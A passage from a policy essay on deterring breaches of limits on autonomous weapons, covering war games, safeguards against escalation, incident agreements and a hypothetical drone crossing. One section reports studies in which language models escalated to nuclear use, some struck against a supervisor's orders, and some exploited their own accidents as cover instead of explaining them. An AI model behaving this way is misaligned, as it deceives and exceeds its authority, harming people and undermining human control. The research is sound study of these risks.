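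The study is relevant to enforcement because it concerns a conditional threat, though Russia's threat protected an invasion rather than a rule that both sides wanted. A nuclear threat is also unusually hard to believe, since carrying it out could be suicidal. South's threat to send drones after infantry is much easier to believe even without automation, so automating it would probably add less credibility.

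Adversaries also have reason to hack software that can retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

### Blaming the machine

Suppose a software fault makes one of North's drones kill one of South's soldiers on foot, and North says so. South's government would find it easier not to retaliate if its public forgave a machine's mistake more readily than an officer's. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public of a country under attack about this.

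*Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies, with 628 participants, of how people blame humans and machines that act independently on the road, in medicine and in military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed those who broke a norm more than those who kept it, and it made no difference whether the offender was a human or a machine. If that holds in war, North would gain little forgiveness by blaming its software. But the participants were judging as bystanders. People whose own soldiers had died might well be harsher, or might not believe the explanation.

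Surveys about weapons have mostly asked people about their own side. For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative American sample, varying how autonomous a system was and measuring how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, from Peace Research Center Prague, reports on a survey of people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for the weapons in similar ways in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. These surveys may help predict whether voters would want a limit on autonomous weapons, but they do not show whether voters would want revenge after an enemy's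 error.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 107 national security experts a crisis between the United States and China in which a new American autonomous weapon, set to fully automatic, misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The players then chose how the United States should respond. A game with players on the Chinese side would be more useful for studying how a limit is enforced, because they would have to decide whether they believed the misfire was an accident.

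### Language models in charge of governments

The same researchers also had language models play the game, and the models chose more aggressively than the experts. Such simulations are cheap, so researchers have run far more of them than games with people. They matter here mainly because armies may use language models to assess incidents and suggest responses.

The main early study is *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which five language models acted for invented nations and could do anything from negotiating trade agreements to launching nuclear weapons. Every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally made a sudden violent move, in rare cases a nuclear one, and no reliable pattern preceded these moves.

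*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, with similar results. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with stronger reasoning did no better. The paper concludes that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armies used such models. That is too strong, because a government can ask a model for advice and still make its own decisions. But a government that lets a model choose its responses could break a limit it meant to keep.

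Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a longer test with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention.

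At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. After a nuclear move of any kind, from an alert to a strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the furthest any of them backed down was to the starting position. A weapons limit that depended on these models backing down when threatened would not last long.

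GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, mostly by holding back while they escalated. When the game had a known final turn, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. This resembles the repeated game, where nothing deters a breach in a round both sides know is the last. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure.

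Payne's simulation of accidents is probably the closest anyone has come to testing what happens when one side misreads a breach. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The model could have explained the accident in its next public statement, but all three models at times treated it as an advantage instead. Claude reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. Contrite tit-for-tat would require the opposite behaviour, because the side that made the mistake has to accept the other side's response.

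An online article, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes the design of these accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened only because the simulation pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen. Real accidents can also escalate a conflict beyond the chosen action, but the share of wars they cause in a simulation depends on how frequent and severe the designer makes them.

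A reply in War on the Rocks raises a more basic objection. The researchers reran crises without giving the models set goals or a menu of moves, and they suggest that models may escalate because of the game's objectives and not because of their own dispositions. They ran only three cases a few times each, and admit that these cannot settle which explanation is right or which of their two changes mattered. The objection is still a good one, because a model told to win and offered a list of moves that includes nuclear strikes is in a different position from one that must preserve an agreement.

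The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios, each with a short list of possible answers and no winner. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. The researchers varied the country and the wording to turn the scenarios into 9,514 questions, and asked each model every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

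In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of the time. Most of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

These rates are far lower than Payne's partly because his models had many more opportunities to use nuclear weapons. Each game gave the two players about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one use. That is less than half of Payne's 95%, so the rest of the gap must come from the models or from the way a crisis builds over many turns.

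For automatic retaliation, the most important result is the models' inconsistency. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. Part of the appeal of automating a response is that it would be the same every time. A simple program that follows a fixed rule can offer that, but a language model judging each incident afresh apparently cannot, at least at the settings used here, which allow some randomness. An enemy facing such a model would have trouble learning what provokes a response.

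One set of 25 scenarios in the benchmark does concern rules. In it, the models judge whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. They differed less on these scenarios than on escalation. But they could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating, with no opponent who responds and no later round.

Payne describes an earlier study of his with Baptiste Alloui-Cros that collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who cheated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and scored disastrously. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The models took into account how long the game was likely to last, as they should in theory. This is the only line of research on models that directly involves reciprocity, but the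 game was abstract, with no drones, law or wreckage to interpret.

### The experiment that is missing

At least one game has also dealt with a rule that the other side might break. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, asked experts how American drones and uncrewed ships could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, the players thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then ignored them.

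That suggests some rules can survive without reciprocity. An uncrewed ship that behaves predictably is less likely to hit anything, whatever the other ship does. But an army that keeps its drones away from enemy infantry while the enemy's drones hunt its soldiers gets the worst outcome in the game between North and South.

Other exercises include the problem of identifying the attacker. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players had to handle an attack of unknown origin in which AI had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. The scenario did not include an enemy who had promised to keep a limit.

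No war game or experiment appears to have combined a limit on autonomy, a suspected breach and a chance to retaliate. Such a game could start with two teams agreeing that their drones may attack vehicles but not people. Later, one team would receive a report that the other team's drone had killed a soldier on foot, along with ambiguous evidence from the wreck. The breach would be real in half of the games and an accident in the rest. Some teams could respond immediately, some would have to wait a week of game time, and some would have set software in advance to respond for them. The game would continue for several more rounds so that researchers could see whether the teams still kept to the limit.

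The experiment would be hard to run because it needs so many players. Testing three kinds of response to two kinds of incident takes six versions of the game. Ten games of each, with two teams of four, would require 480 people, more than four times the 107 experts in the game with the misfiring weapon. Researchers could use students, or use language models to find out which versions are worth running with officers. They would also need officers from several countries, because Lin-Greenberg's officers were all American, and armies may differ in how readily they believe that an enemy's drone made a mistake.

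## Ways to keep a response from escalating

Nobody has run that experiment, so governments have to judge each safeguard by working out what it would change between a breach and the response. Software responding without human involvement would sense an event, classify it, attribute it, choose a response and launch it. The other side would then have to interpret what had happened. South can adopt some safeguards by itself, while others need North's agreement. Most safeguards weaken deterrence somewhat.

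### Safeguards South can adopt alone

Requiring a person to order every response adds someone who can refuse. Against drones, this barely weakens deterrence, since a minister can approve a response within hours. The bigger problem is that the person may approve whatever the software recommends, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. The rule therefore has to name an official senior enough to refuse, and require that official to look at the evidence as well as the software's conclusion. The rule could be riskier for nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in a 2021 CNAS report that a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might launch sooner on an ambiguous warning if it could not rely on automatic retaliation.

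A fixed delay, such as a week, mainly helps with attribution, because it gives South time to examine the wreck and North time to discover its own mistake and explain it. By the earlier arithmetic, a week's delay weakens the deterrent by about 2%, assuming every week of the war is much like the next. But if North plans a four-day offensive, it could hunt infantry throughout and take the ground before South responded. South could shorten the delay when breaches come in large numbers, which is also when the evidence is strongest, and it need not delay return fire at all.

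South can require repeated evidence before it classifies North's conduct as a breach. This lets North commit a few breaches without a response, but South can reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for different responses. One alarm might be enough for South to question North privately, which harms nobody if the alarm is false. South might wait for several alarms and a captured drone before it drops the limit. If both armies kept sealed records of their strikes, South could ask for the record of one particular strike, and a refusal would be evidence of a breach.

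A public warning with a deadline tells North in advance what South objects to and how to prevent the punishment, which changes how North interprets the response. Germany's first threat to shackle the Dieppe prisoners gave Britain time to reply, and Germany dropped the threat for a month. The law of reprisal also requires a warning. But North can go on hunting until the deadline and then pull its infantry back. South's ministers may also feel bound to carry out a public threat even if their evidence proves unreliable, so it makes sense for South to ask North privately first.

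A state can help keep an exchange from escalating by capping the size of its responses. Suppose South never answers with more than three-quarters of what it suffered. If North does the same, all the responses together add up to at most four times the first, even if both sides answer every time. But armies tend to think the blows they receive are heavier than the ones they give. If North answers each time with 20% more than it suffered while South keeps to its cap, the responses still shrink over time, but they can add up to 22 times South's first response. If North adds a third or more, they may not shrink at all.

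The cap cannot go much below three-quarters. With the payoffs used earlier, and a next round that counts 0.9 as much as this one, a tit-for-tat response has to reduce North's payoff by at least 74% as much as a full response would. A cap of three-quarters therefore leaves South almost no room to forgive or miss breaches. South would also need a way to measure the size of its response. The easiest is probably to suspend the limit only in the sector where the breach happened and for a set number of days.

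South could also promise never to answer with autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a government may be unable to recall weapons operating without a radio link, so that attacks continue after leaders have agreed to stop. They compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty had been signed because the news had not reached them. Of the six safeguards, this promise weakens deterrence the most. If piloted drones already kill most of the infantry, as in Ukraine, South would have little left to threaten, and North could break the limit knowing that South would keep it. South would keep more deterrence if the promise still let it respond with autonomous weapons that switch themselves off after a few minutes.

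Horowitz and Scharre also suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous craft fire only if someone fires at them. If every navy adopted it, no craft would deliberately start a fight. But a craft that mistook a collision for gunfire would still shoot first, and a rival cannot readily check what rules the craft follows in an emergency, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024).

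### Safeguards that need both sides

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. A hotline helps with attribution, because North can say that a strike was an accident, and it lets South explain a response. It also gives North an easy excuse, so South could ask for a small concession, such as moving the unit responsible away from the front, before accepting the explanation. A hotline is useless if nobody answers it, and the 2024 CNAS study found that China seemed to treat military links as a reward for good American behaviour, although they may be most useful when relations are worst.

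Two governments could also agree to mark autonomous craft, for example with paint, lights or a radio signal, to show how much each craft does by itself. Horowitz and Scharre accept that this works only if each side has a strong reason to be truthful, and that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none. Observers can see the markings but can't check whether the software matches them. Markings would also make a drone easier to shoot down, so they are better suited to ships and aircraft that meet in peacetime than to drones over a trench.

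The 2024 study recommends a signal to show that a government has lost control of a craft, which looks more promising. A ship that cannot manoeuvre already gives a similar signal by showing two red lights, one above the other. North would have a reason to use the signal honestly, because South would then be less likely to think North had ordered the craft's next move. South would lose little by believing the signal, because it could still shoot the craft down.

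The best-known rules for military incidents are in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out how ships should signal, and had the two navies consult regularly. Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, though two Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the Black Sea in 1988. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it, and the drone crashed. According to CNAS (2024), the fighter's behaviour would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

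Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous craft. It is attractive mainly because it would regulate what a craft visibly does. South can see that a boat has come too close even if it cannot see whether software is steering it. South would give up little deterrence, because such rules mostly concern conduct that benefits neither side.

Agreements like this can also limit the weapons used when they fail to prevent a fight. India and China had promised not to use firearms near their disputed border, and when their troops clashed in 2020 they mostly fought with fists and clubs. The clashes were still deadly, and the 2024 study notes that cooperation has broken down since then. According to War on the Rocks, exercises also suggest that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, partly because governments may then want to use uncrewed craft for moves that risk nobody's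 life.

Neutral fact-finding deals with attribution directly. In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. They sank one trawler and killed two fishermen, and Britain prepared its fleet for war. The two governments instead sent the dispute to a commission of five admirals from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The commission found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation.

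That inquiry took about four months, which is slightly too slow for tit-for-tat in the example of a war with a one in ten chance of ending each month. Modern inquiries also depend on consent. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions created a standing fact-finding commission. Its first inquiry, in 2017, examined a mine explosion that destroyed a ceasefire monitors' vehicle in eastern Ukraine. Russia withdrew its general consent to the commission in 2019, and the United States and China never gave theirs. During a war, a neutral laboratory could more easily examine a wreck in a third country than send inspectors to the front.

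### What the United States, China and Russia have in 2026

The United States and China have a 1998 agreement on consultations about safety at sea and 2014 rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their navies reviewed how those rules were working at a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to the 2024 CNAS study, such agreements would need updating for uncrewed ships and fully autonomous aircraft.

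Newer measures are less settled. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese summary does not specify whether the channel covers weapons. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss further ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum talks, according to a South China Morning Post story cited by the Russian magazine Profile.

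Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is close to the first safeguard above, but a few drones sent in response to a breach would probably not count as a major operation.

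The United States and Russia still have the hotline and the 1972 agreement, which predates armed drones. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of all three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

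None of these pairs appears to have agreed on markings for autonomous craft or on incident rules specific to them. Russia and Ukraine need such measures most but have no comparable agreement, although their prisoner exchanges show that they can still make practical arrangements.

### Substitutes for a response in kind

Governments can also respond to a breach without copying it, through sanctions, prosecution, export controls or public exposure, or by helping the victim. These responses carry less risk of repeated retaliation at the front. They have a mixed record against breaches of weapons rules, and their success depends heavily on who committed the breach.

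Public exposure did little to stop Iraq from using chemical weapons against Iran. United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in Iran, and in 1986 they identified Iraqi forces as the users, but Iraq kept using them until the war ended in 1988. Exposure worked better in Yemen. When Britain confirmed in December 2016 that the Saudi-led coalition had dropped British-made cluster bombs there, Saudi Arabia said it would stop using them. Saudi Arabia depended on Britain for weapons, and Britain had joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions.

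The largest success came in Syria, but a threat of force helped bring it about. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, helped broker a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The success was partial, because Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. Nobody could credibly threaten Russia or the United States with air strikes.

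The sanctions over tear gas probably failed partly because Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion, so a few more made little difference. Nobody seems to have offered to lift any if Russia stopped using the gas, and without such an offer a government gains nothing by returning to restraint.

Courts are slower still. Frans van Anraat, a businessman, sold Iraq the raw material for mustard gas in the 1980s, and a Dutch court convicted him only in 2005. Major powers can also protect their own officials. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In their November declaration, Xi, Putin and Trump agreed that the court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

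Export controls work best when a weapon requires unusual ingredients. Western governments began coordinating controls on chemical weapons ingredients in 1985, in response to Iraq's attacks. A self-targeting drone, however, can be built mostly from parts a hobbyist can buy. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in November 2026, but the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did not need chips that advanced.

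Against major powers, this record mostly supports the view in Scharre and Lamberth's CNAS study that armies at war fear reprisal more than disapproval. Helping the victim depends less than the other substitutes on what the offender thinks of it, because it reduces what a breach achieves. If foreign jammers, nets and interceptors cut North's payoff from hunting alone from 5 to 4, North gains 1 from a single breach instead of 2, and tit-for-tat deters the breach as long as the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. In the war with a one in ten chance of ending each month, South could then take ten months to respond instead of three. So the substitutes may be most useful for allowing a slow and careful response in kind to still deter breaches.

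### One drone across the river

Suppose North and South have agreed that neither will send self-targeting drones across a river. South's jammers cut one of North's drones off from its satellite signal. The drone drifts over the river and hits a fuel truck, killing the two soldiers inside. North's commanders do not know that it crossed.

Under automatic retaliation, South's software detects the explosion within seconds and correctly determines that the drone was North's and the truck was outside the agreed area. But the programmers did not allow for a drone that South's own jamming had sent off course, so the software launches ten drones to hunt vehicles in three of North's sectors. They arrive a quarter of an hour later, and North's software classifies the attack as an unprovoked breach.

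If each sector has a 40% chance of answering in the same way, there is a 56% chance that the exchange dies out by itself. Otherwise it keeps growing. Five hours after South's first launch, the two armies would be launching an average of more than 80 responses of ten drones each every 15 minutes, if they had enough drones. Both governments have to switch off their software at about the same time to end the exchange, and drones already in the air may keep searching for targets until their batteries run out. Each government also has records that seem to show the other started it.

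Suppose instead that South's ministers must approve any response, and can do so only after a warning and a week's delay. South's gunners can still shoot down any drone that crosses. By midday engineers have the wreck, and its flight log shows that the drone lost its satellite signal three kilometres short of the river, at a time that matches the jammer's records. South calls North, gives the time and place, and asks for an explanation. North finds that one drone is missing, admits it, and moves its launch sites back to leave room for drift. The two soldiers are still dead, but both sides keep the limit.

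The delay hurts South more if North sent the drone on purpose. Suppose there is no jamming in the log, North denies everything, and six more drones cross within three days. South publishes its evidence and announces that, unless the crossings stop, it will send its own self-targeting drones over the same stretch of river for a week, starting on the eighth day. By then North has had an extra week to attack targets, and South has lost more trucks. But North knows where its own trucks will be in danger, for how long, and how to prevent it.

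The hardest case is if North blames jamming for every crossing, since South could rarely prove otherwise at a heavily jammed front. South could accept that explanation once and then treat any later crossing as a breach, whatever the cause, which would give North a reason to keep its drones well back. But South could then create breaches by jamming North's drones near the river. The agreement would work better if it barred both armies' self-targeting drones from a strip on each side of the river, wide enough that a drone that loses its signal comes down before it reaches the other bank.
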